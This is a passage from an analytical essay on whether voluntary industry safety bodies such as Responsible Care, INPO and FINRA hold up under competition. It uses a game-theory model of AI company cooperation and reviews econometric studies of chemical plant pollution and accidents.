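Customers can also press members to stay. Chemical companies buy a great deal from one another, and Barnett and King note suggestions that large ones have used their purchasing power to make suppliers take part in Responsible Care. A supplier that would lose its main customer by leaving has a much stronger reason to stay than one that would lose a workshop. However, the evidence is only a few anecdotes, and Barnett and King leave open what holds such programmes together.

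### When AI companies have reason to cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask what would make it worthwhile for AI companies to be careful when their rivals might not be. They define cooperation as each company spending enough on safety because it expects the others to do the same. The companies still compete in everything else.

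Suppose two companies can each be careful or careless. The outcome is worth a to one of them if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless, and d if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, being careful is the better choice when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this. One is high trust (a high p). The other four change the payoffs, and so how much trust a company needs. The example below starts with a = 10, b = 4, c = 8 and d = 6, and changes one payoff at a time by 1.

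| Factor | What it means | Change | Being careful pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | None | 0.50 |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | a rises to 11 | 0.40 |
| Low exposure | A company loses less by being careful alone | b rises to 5 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | A company gains less by being careless alone | c falls to 7 | 0.40 |
| Shared downside | Both lose more if both are careless | d falls to 5 | 0.33 |

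If c is 14 instead of 8, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust is enough to produce cooperation. Only repeated dealings or a change in the payoffs can do so. Askell and colleagues expect close competition between the leading companies to raise c, because a small saving of time may put one of them ahead, and to lower p, because each knows that the other faces the same temptation.

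A consortium could raise p by confirming that members have done their tests. It could also raise b by having members share the cost of safety research, which makes being careful alone less expensive. Askell and colleagues recommend joint research on safety problems, correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests, opening AI development to more oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

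Askell and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that companies care only about profit and gain at least moderately from being first. They acknowledge that later entrants sometimes do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also note that real companies can be careful to different degrees and may break an agreement without meaning to. They identify factors to look for in the record of AI companies but offer no data on whether cooperation has worked.

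### Calmer investors and safer plants

If accidents at members' plants did less harm to the industry's share prices, while members cut their emissions no faster than other companies, Responsible Care may have protected shareholders without making anyone safer. Much of its early effort went into public relations. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, which could reassure visitors even if the plants were unsafe, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising.

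Barnett and King accept much of this, but reply that critics have misunderstood the purpose of such a programme, which may be to stop outsiders from punishing a whole industry for one company's mistake. It can do that whether or not members' performance improves. They add that disclosure has some public value, because people who live near a plant learn about risks the company might otherwise have kept to itself.

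This reply convincingly explains why companies stay, but it is a much weaker defence of the programme's safety commitments, and it doesn't show that those commitments could withstand competition. The US codes let each company move at its own pace, so a member seldom had to choose between following the codes and keeping its customers. A rule that delays a product by two months forces that choice, and we can't tell from the share prices or the membership figures how chemical companies would have responded to such a rule.

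Concern for reputation can still push a consortium towards stricter rules if outsiders find out what its members do. Barnett and King write that Responsible Care changed its leaders partly because several articles had suggested that the programme was not reducing pollution, and that the new leaders reportedly disciplined some lax members. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to help discipline their members.

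## The view that they hold only with a regulator behind them

A third group of scholars and officials thinks informal pressure works on companies only because they know what a government could do to them. An existing regulator can punish a company that ignores its consortium's warnings. Without a regulator, companies may still keep their promises because they fear a new law would be worse. Most of the evidence about existing regulators comes from INPO, the nuclear utilities' safety institute.

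The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when each knew that another serious accident at any plant could finish the industry. Rees gave peer pressure much of the credit for making plants safer, but thought it depended on the federal regulator, the NRC, as the "gorilla in the closet".

### How INPO judges a plant

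INPO describes its methods in its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. It evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a full review by 18 to 25 experts and a visit by a smaller team. Some of these experts work for other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, study the plant's records and compare what they find with INPO's standards, which often go beyond federal rules. The team then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

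The utility's chief executive hears the result in person at a closing meeting. Rees also described a yearly conference where INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each utility's score. The chemical association similarly used shame in its closed meetings, but INPO based its scores on inspections rather than on companies' own reports of their progress.

A bad score also costs money. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, and a plant's rating affects its premium and coverage, according to former utility executive Wallace's *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011). If the plant still doesn't improve, INPO's chief executive takes the matter up with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. In its first 15 years, INPO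 persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010).

INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly to its teams. If a plant breaches federal rules, however, INPO tells the utility to report it, and must make sure that the NRC hears of it if the utility does not. NRC staff may also watch evaluations if the utility agrees. Because the public cannot see the scores, membership could become a smoke screen of the kind King and Lenox described, but the confidentiality does not hide a bad plant from its insurer.

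Wallace reports that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that it gained more authority only after senior executives had reviewed its work. In the 1980s a typical US reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91 per cent and typically had no automatic shutdowns. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the NRC was regulating the same plants and owners also earn more from reactors that run reliably.

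### Peach Bottom

The case that best shows what INPO could and could not do alone is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter about it to a committee of the company's board. The company's own president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC. It gives this order of events:

| Date | INPO | NRC |
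|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds that performance is declining; warns the chief executive | |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5 and calls its standards "unacceptably low" | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises the company's management and summons the chief executive to Washington |
| November 1986 | Raises the score to 4 after some improvement | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders the plant to shut down |
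| September 1987 | Evaluates the plant again and returns it to a 5 | Rejects the company's claim that the problems lie mainly at the plant rather than at head office |
| January 1988 | Tells the board that the company's culture needs major changes | |

Neither organisation discovered the misconduct that led to the shutdown. In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to help make its operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw on shift, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received information on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the shutdown a week later. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant had been asleep at once, the Los Angeles Times reported in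 *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including its share of what was then the largest fine in the NRC's history.

INPO had identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to correct it. Pate's chronology mentions no occasion in those years when INPO took its concerns to the NRC. The NRC's own criticism in 1986 hadn't worked either. The company was able to put off the problem until an order stopped the plant from earning money.

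INPO had more influence after the order. Pate asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the NRC and the other utilities that owned shares in the plant. Austin resigned within weeks, and the chief executive, James Everett, retired in April. TMIA, a campaign group critical of the plant, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) told the NRC that its board had elected a new president in March and intended to make the same person chief executive. The NRC's *SALP Board Report* (1988), a regular assessment of the plant, concluded that the company had responded fully only after the NRC and other outside organisations prodded it.

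INPO's letter probably helped remove the executives, but by the time the board received it, the plant had been shut for nine months. We can't tell whether the board would have acted on the same letter in 1986. Peach Bottom is also the kind of case that becomes public. When a private warning from INPO persuades a utility to fix its plant, the NRC has no reason to issue an order, and outsiders may never hear about it. The known cases may therefore make INPO look more dependent on the NRC than it is.

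### Is it the regulator or the insurer?

*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives taking part and hearing criticism from their peers in private, and much less to federal authority and penalties. Peach Bottom is evidence against this explanation, because its chief executive heard a great deal of private criticism and responded defensively.

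Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, gives a stronger rival explanation. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners share the cost of compensating the public after a large accident at any plant, so each utility has a direct financial interest in how the others run their reactors. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

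If so, INPO has a powerful sanction that doesn't depend on the NRC's judgement of a plant. It still depends on government, because Congress created the shared liability and federal rules require owners to insure their plants against accident damage. A drone maker that lost its insurance might decide to fly without any, but the law doesn't let a reactor owner operate uninsured. An insurer can therefore do some of a regulator's work, provided the law requires companies to buy insurance.

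After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, called INPO a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute" for it. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concludes that the offshore industry will not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that companies must also change how they treat safety because oversight alone is not enough.

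### Utilities that barely competed

One objection to using INPO as evidence about competition is that most US utilities were local monopolies when it was founded. State officials set their prices, largely to cover their costs, and customers could not switch to a neighbouring utility. A company could therefore spend more on safety than its neighbours without losing business to them, and it gave up no competitive advantage by telling them about a faulty pump.

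Utilities faced almost no competitive pressure, though they did have money at stake, as Peach Bottom shows. The state also ordered Philadelphia Electric to cut its rates by $37 million a year while the plant was shut. That is a financial reason to keep a reactor running, but a company can have that reason without having any competitors.

This changed in the late 1990s, when many states opened their wholesale electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The NRC (1997) predicted in a speech to NEIL's annual meeting that financial decision-makers would become more important to safe operation. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

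The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), using several measures of safety. Comparing the sold reactors before and after their sale would not have been enough, because safety might have been changing everywhere. Hausman therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change at reactors that were not sold. Suppose that incidents fell from five a year to three at the sold reactors, and from five to four at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer incident a year, because one of the two would probably have disappeared anyway. (These numbers only illustrate the method.)

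Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. She argued that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down after an incident sells no electricity, and its owner can no longer count on regulated prices to recover the loss.

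The design assumes that the two groups of reactors would have followed similar paths without the sales. The estimated benefit would be too high if, for example, the sold reactors had been worse run and would have caught up anyway. A sale also gave a reactor a new owner as well as exposing it to market prices. The new owner often ran many reactors and could apply lessons from one to the others, so some of the improvement may have come from that experience rather than from competition.

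Other countries' experience suggests that competition alone does not improve performance. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) extended earlier US research to reactors worldwide and found that the effects of market reform on reliability varied widely by country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. US reactors substantially outperformed those in some countries that had opened their markets earlier and more fully. These results make it harder to credit the US improvement to competition alone, although they concern reliability rather than safety.

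INPO also survived the change. Every organisation licensed to run a US commercial nuclear plant has been a member continuously, and INPO says that utilities still value sharing operating experience, although some now compete. Because of this competition, members don't share power-market data, and INPO expects them not to use its information for competitive advantage.

This is good evidence that a consortium can survive the arrival of competition when a regulator and an insurer back it, but weaker evidence about the kind of competition that frontier AI companies or the drone makers face. A reactor owner that stops for a week of repairs loses a week's sales but can sell at the market price as soon as the reactor restarts, whereas a drone maker that tests for an extra forty days may lose a customer for years. Safety and profit therefore require the same decisions far more often at a reactor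 than in a race to release a product. And because both INPO and the NRC oversaw the reactors throughout, we can't learn from Hausman's comparison how the new owners would have behaved without either.

### What brokers cannot refuse

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for US stockbrokers, has much more legal power than INPO. The leading AI companies have reportedly taken it as the model for their planned standards authority. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. It writes rules, examines firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. It can also bar individuals from the industry.

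The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. This oversight protects firms from rivals who might use the rules against them, which was one of King and Lenox's worries about letting competitors punish one another. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

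| | Drone makers' council | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Legally yes, but it may struggle to get insurance | Almost never |
| What is the heaviest penalty? | Expulsion, after which it can still sell drones | Suspension of membership | Expulsion, which ends most of its business |
| What does government do? | Nothing | The NRC licenses and inspects the plants | The SEC supervises FINRA itself |

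Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was once voluntary. The association registered in 1939 under a law Congress had passed the year before to allow brokers to form such groups. It could forbid members to give outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Firms that stayed out had to trade on worse terms, which gave them a strong selective incentive, in Olson's sense, to join. Some still stayed out, and the SEC came to regulate them directly until 1983, when Congress required nearly all of them to join.

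FINRA's long life is therefore weak evidence about whether voluntary bodies last, since a broker who dislikes its rules cannot leave and keep trading. A standards authority for AI could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook without making membership a condition of doing business. Lenox's point about voluntary programmes would then apply to it, and a company facing a large fine could resign.

### Promises made to ward off a law

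A more sceptical version of this view holds that companies form safety bodies mainly to prevent legislation. Givel's *Motivation of chemical industry social responsibility through Responsible Care* (2007) is often cited in support. It drew on internal chemical industry documents and concluded that the programme aimed to change public opinion while the industry opposed stricter and more expensive laws. *Measuring and Controlling Sustainability* cites Givel and others for the claim that public pressure grew with each chemical disaster and forced the industry to act. It also mentions an argument that the programme's origins go back to the 1976 accident at Seveso in Italy, eight years before Bhopal.

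The industry describes its motives differently. The Chemical Industries Association, which runs Responsible Care in Britain, calls it a commitment to continual improvement in health, safety and the environment, and to openness about companies' activities. The association says that members must follow the programme's principles and that their performance has clearly improved.

Both accounts can be true. A manager may want both to reduce accidents and to avoid a law, and a programme meant to prevent a law may need to make plants safer to convince legislators. Internal documents are better evidence of motive than an association's publicity because they were not written for the public. But they show why companies started a programme, and companies can keep one going for other reasons. The sceptical argument is more useful for predicting when companies will weaken their promises than for explaining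 their motives.

Suppose a new law would cost each of the four drone makers $20 million a year, while the council's sixty-day testing rule costs each $5 million. If the rule cuts the chance of a law from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, it saves each company an expected $8 million and is worth keeping. Then an election brings in a government that dislikes regulation. The chance of a law is now only 15 per cent without the rule and 10 per cent with it, so the rule saves each company an expected $1 million and still costs $5 million. Each company would now be better off dropping the rule, even though its rivals haven't changed what they do.

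By the same calculation, the rule is also worth little when a law is almost certain. If it would only cut the chance of a law from 90 per cent to 85 per cent, it again saves just $1 million. Companies might keep the rule to prepare for the law or influence its contents, but they would have little hope of preventing the law. On this argument, voluntary promises should be strongest when legislation is likely enough to worry companies but they still think they can stop it.

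The threat of a law also leaves the free-rider problem unsolved. If one of the four companies stopped following the rule, the chance of a law might rise from 10 per cent to 15 per cent. That company would save $5 million on testing and lose an expected $1 million. Each of the others would have the same incentive to stop, because a new law would apply to careful and careless companies alike. The NRC, by contrast, could shut one company's plant, Peach Bottom, and leave the others running.

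Competition would also raise the cost of following the rule, so we can separate its effect from that of a weaker threat of regulation only in cases where one changed without the other. The opening of electricity markets was nearly such a case. Competition increased while the NRC kept its powers, and safety held up. The reverse may now be happening at the same plants, because the NRC plans to carry out fewer inspections. If it does, and if INPO's influence depends on the regulator, some utilities should become slower to fix the problems INPO finds, whether or not they face more competition.

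## Whether membership made chemical companies safer

Every US utility with a reactor belongs to INPO, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with its members. Responsible Care is easier to study because most chemical companies never joined it. In King and Lenox's data, members were fewer than one in ten companies but owned about a third of the plants. Federal law requires both members and non-members to report toxic emissions and serious accidents, and economists have used these reports to test whether membership made companies safer.

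### From self-assessment to outside audits

The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, a decade that included the Bhopal disaster. Canada's chemical association introduced Responsible Care to its members in 1986. The US association followed on 31 October 1988, according to Debra Phillips, who later ran its programme. King and Lenox date the members' approval to October 1989 and treat 1990 as the programme's first year.

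The association made participation a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices. They covered pollution prevention, process safety (avoiding fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health and safety, transport, safe use by customers, and communication with people who lived near plants. Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report that its chief executive signed but nobody outside the company had to check.

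The association had a reason to be lenient with its members. Nash points out that an association that acts as a regulator may alienate its members, who could leave and still get many of the benefits of its lobbying.

Campaigners soon found gaps between the codes and what companies did. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that only 17 per cent of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by people from other chemical companies, but when the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the required information.

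In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to introduce third-party certification, in which an independent auditor checks that a member follows the rules. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Phillips gives several reasons for the change. The law had caught up with much of the programme, and the share of its requirements that went beyond US regulation fell from 87 per cent in 1988 to 25 per cent by 2002. Performance had also levelled off in some areas. Outsiders gave the programme little credit and were calling for independent oversight.

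Members today must sign the guiding principles, publish safety and environmental figures, follow codes on process safety, product safety and security, and undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council. They must renew their certification every three years, according to *Chemical Responsible Care* by BSI, a certification company. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* also lists nearly 100 partner organisations in the programme, such as transport and warehouse companies. In February 2026 Canada's association agreed to make the US certification model the only one open to its members, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026). The American Chemistry Council (2026) announced two new manufacturing members that June.

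The organisation has therefore survived, and companies still want to join. Li and colleagues wrote that, by 2014, the council had never expelled a member for failing to comply. They also reported that it refused to give them membership data despite repeated calls and emails. Twenty-one state legislators urged the council to expel three makers of flame retardants for breaching Responsible Care, according to SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*.

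### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to study 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Manufacturing plants must report to this federal database if they have ten or more employees and handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical.

King and Lenox weighted each chemical according to the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law, so that more dangerous chemicals counted for more. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

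They then compared plants within narrow sectors, because making artificial fibres, for example, releases far more dangerous chemicals than making industrial gases. For each sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

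Large companies, chemical specialists and companies with well-known names were more likely to join. King and Lenox measured fame by asking MBA students which names and brands they recognised. Members also polluted more than other companies of their size and sector, and tended to work in dirtier sectors. This fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

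King and Lenox next measured how quickly each company and plant improved compared with the rest of its sector. A negative number in this table means members improved more slowly than non-members.

| Method | Companies | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members | −0.045 (statistically significant) | −0.021 (statistically significant) |
| Fixed effects | −0.070 (not significant) | −0.009 (not significant) |

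The fixed-effects method compares each company or plant with itself at other times, which removes the influence of lasting differences, such as an unusual product or an old building. But it can't measure the effect of membership from companies that belonged throughout 1990–1996 or never belonged, so the estimate depends entirely on the few that joined or left.

For companies, the estimated gap grew but became much less precise, so it was no longer statistically significant. For plants, the gap shrank towards zero. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but are more confident that it did not speed it up.

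They also compared how much members' and non-members' progress changed after the programme began, a method Hausman later used for nuclear reactors. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of emission reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. This difference remained significant with fixed effects. Measured by plant, members' rate rose by about 6 points and non-members' by 13.

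Total toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members were making progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, a comparison of the two groups would miss some of the programme's benefit.

The data had other weaknesses. King and Lenox had to estimate plants' sizes in earlier years, partly from yearly production ratios that the plants reported. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argue that these ratios were unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

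### Correcting for who joins

The companies that joined might have differed from the rest in ways that no database records. They would have improved slowly even in a helpful programme if they had the hardest pollution problems to solve, and quickly even in a useless one if they were already determined to clean up.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for both possibilities with instrumental variables. An instrument is something that makes a company more or less likely to join but affects its pollution only through membership. Researchers can use it to separate the effect of membership from the effect of other differences between companies that join and companies that don't.

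Their draft uses Dow as an example. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow to clean up a plant there. Dow then has less to lose by promising to reduce pollution, so it is more likely to join Responsible Care. Joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme, although nobody in New Jersey has any say over that plant. If such plants then become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, membership is the likely reason.

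This method works only for companies with more than one plant. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used two other instruments: whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its part of the industry.

A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001 found that, on average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel between three and four years of that decline. Membership also raised pollution intensity, which is pollution relative to plant size, by 15.1 per cent.

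The draft covered 2,735 plants, and in several analyses members' air pollution intensity rose by 7 to 9 per cent. The size of the increase depends on the sample and method, but neither version of the paper found that membership reduced pollution intensity on average.

The Dow example also shows how the method could go wrong. Engineers might learn a cleaner process in New Jersey and take it to Louisiana, where the plant would then improve whether or not Dow joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that this has little effect, and they tested that assumption statistically. Even if the effect were larger, it would make the programme look better than it was, so it could not explain why members' pollution rose.

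The increase is consistent with moral hazard, but the estimate does not show that this was the cause.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. The economists counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to OSHA, the workplace regulator.

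Before any adjustment, members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants and non-members had 1.12, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the slides for a talk by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran. That comparison is unfair if members ran larger or more dangerous plants, so the study adjusted for plant size, pollution, past inspections and other characteristics.

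The study also needed an instrument, a variable that affected accidents only by affecting whether a company joined Responsible Care. It used hazardous air pollutants as a share of a company's toxic emissions. Federal rules already required strict controls on these pollutants, so a company that emitted a lot of them could join at little extra cost. The equipment that burns or absorbs them before they leave a plant does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the share should not affect accidents in other ways.

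With this correction, membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3 per cent. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with non-members' plants that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of 0.66. The economists estimated that even this smaller reduction saves $180 million a year.

The evidence for the larger estimate is weak. The estimate was significant only at the 10 per cent level, rather than the usual 5 per cent, and the estimated effect on fatal accidents was not significant even at 10 per cent. If a fall of 2.99 accidents per 100 plants is a 69.3 per cent reduction, members would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members.

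The study's results for a narrower group of accidents are harder still to accept. Membership reduced accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the programme's codes by 5.75 per 100 plants, or 85.9 per cent. That implies about 6.7 such accidents per 100 plants without the programme, which is more than the study's rate for all accidents. This can't be right, because these accidents are a subset of the total. The study is therefore better evidence that accidents fell than of how much they fell.

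Later data also raise doubts about the instrument. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, an appendix to their published study, applied a similar method to data from 1995–2004. Companies with a larger share of hazardous air pollutants were, if anything, less likely to be members, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found them more likely to be. Li and colleagues found no reduction in accidents from membership in those years, and only weak evidence of a reduction in 2005–2010.

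The two sets of results are consistent if the programme helped mainly in its early years. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that early members may have gained the most, or that the rest of the industry later caught up.

### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to the costs and financial benefits of each improvement. Preventing accidents saves a company money because an accident can damage a plant, lead to legal claims and raise insurance costs. Cutting emissions brings a smaller return, particularly when the law does not restrict the chemical.

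Preventing accidents can also be fairly cheap. Much depends on whether senior managers notice problems and correct them, and the programme reminded them to do this through the signed yearly reports, the plants' own safety audits and pressure from other chief executives at regional meetings. Workers cooperated because they were most likely to get hurt. Reducing pollution more often means redesigning a process or buying equipment, which takes money as well as managers' attention.

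This explanation fits both results, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compared only two outcomes, and the accident result is uncertain. If they are right, the programme helped companies do what was already in their interest. That is a discouraging precedent for rules that cost companies sales, such as the drone makers' sixty-day test.

### What outside auditors changed

Compulsory certification provided the outside checks that King and Lenox had recommended. It also allowed researchers to compare members, before and after 2005, with companies that never faced the requirement.

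In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Their 2014 draft also found no significant effect, using a larger sample of 1,460 plants and 956 companies that started in 1995. The published sample is a trimmed version of the draft's.

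Accident counts from the draft show how little changed:

| Average number of accidents a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Other plants | 5.9 | 6.0 |

With so few accidents, even a useful improvement is hard to detect. The draft's main estimate was that certification added 0.09 accidents a year per 100 plants, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.4 fewer to 0.6 more. Members' average rate over the whole period was about 0.8 accidents a year per 100 plants, so the data are consistent with certification having halved their accidents or having had no effect.

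In 2014 Li and colleagues cited an unpublished paper that had found certification reduced members' emissions, and concluded that outside checks might help in areas where a programme was failing. Two of that paper's three authors also worked on the accident study. The published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, on average. The 2014 conclusion about outside checks has therefore lost its main support.

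King wrote in an article for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have encouraged the council to adopt certification, but these two studies give little reason to think that certification made plants cleaner or safer.

One reason may be that auditors certify a company's management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, carrying them out and correcting mistakes. A company can have excellent procedures and still choose modest goals. According to Phillips, some members similarly worried before the change that the programme would come to focus more on paperwork than ethics.

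King and Lenox also wanted penalties, and an auditor's criticism matters less if the council never expels anyone for ignoring it. The studies are therefore evidence that outside checks are not enough by themselves, but they don't show whether checks backed by a real threat of expulsion would work.

### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's figures are far more flattering. *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) reports that members' rate of workplace injuries and illnesses reached a record low for the third year in a row, having fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017. The council calculates that members are five times safer than US manufacturing as a whole and three times safer than the chemical industry overall. It also reports that the most serious class of process safety incidents fell by 22 per cent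 between 2017 and 2024, and that transport incidents fell by about 35 per cent between 2017 and 2023.

These improvements may be real, but the figures don't show that the programme caused them. We would need to know how injuries changed at similar companies outside it, because new equipment or stricter regulation could have made both groups safer. The comparison with manufacturing is less useful because it includes factories whose work has little in common with running a chemical plant. Other chemical companies are a better comparison, but members are larger, and some may have been safer before they joined.

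The result also depends on the measure. The council's main figure is injuries and illnesses relative to the size of the workforce, whereas Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted severe accidents per 100 plants. Members can do better on the first measure and worse on the second if their plants employ more people. A company can also have very few minor injuries and still be at risk of a rare explosion. The council's figures come largely from members, and the council states that it does not independently verify them.

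### The missing comparison with competition

All these studies compare members with non-members, or the same companies before and after a change in the programme's rules. None compares periods of mild and fierce competition, so a member that cut corners because a rival undercut its prices would look the same in the data as one that had never taken the codes seriously.

The draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger includes a measure related to competition, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. Four companies with 25 per cent each give an index of 2,500, and twenty companies with 5 per cent each give 500. The economists included it so that differences between concentrated and crowded markets would not distort their estimate of the effect of membership. To find out whether competition weakened the programme, they would have needed to test whether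 members did worse, compared with non-members, in more competitive markets.

Even that test would be imperfect, because two companies can compete fiercely for the same customers and twenty can compete very little if each sells in its own region. The index also doesn't measure how much business a company would lose by following Responsible Care.

The council's decision to require certification is the closest this record comes to a test under economic strain. Phillips writes that the US chemical industry was in a downturn at the time, and that members worried about the cost of new systems and audits. A majority still supported the change, which shows that a voluntary body can adopt a more expensive rule during a downturn.

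Companies probably accepted the cost of certification more easily than they would have accepted a delayed product launch. Every member had to pay it, so no member gained an advantage over another, though non-members avoided the expense. Some companies also had customers who wanted proof of compliance with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The council offered a combined certificate that covered both requirements with a single audit.

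Some companies may have left instead. King and Lenox put the association's membership at about 180 companies in 2000, while Phillips put it at more than 120 a few years later, when certification was under way. The two counts may cover different types of member, and mergers could account for part of the fall. Without a list of who left and why, we can't tell whether certification, the downturn or something else caused it.

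A better test would follow chemical companies through a change in competition that affected only some markets, such as a surge of cheap imports. If members in the affected markets fell behind on safety while members elsewhere did not, competition would be a likely cause. Comparing members with non-members in the affected markets would then show whether the programme had protected safety by limiting how much members cut back.

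## Whether social media companies left or stayed and did less

Social media companies compete for the same users and advertisers, and some have dropped or reduced their voluntary safety commitments. Twitter, which became X in 2023, has left both GIFCT, the forum against terrorist material online that it helped to found, and the European Union's code on disinformation, whose signatories promise to limit the spread of false and misleading content. Google, Meta and Microsoft have stayed in both, but Google now promises less under the EU code than it did in 2022.

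### How GIFCT works

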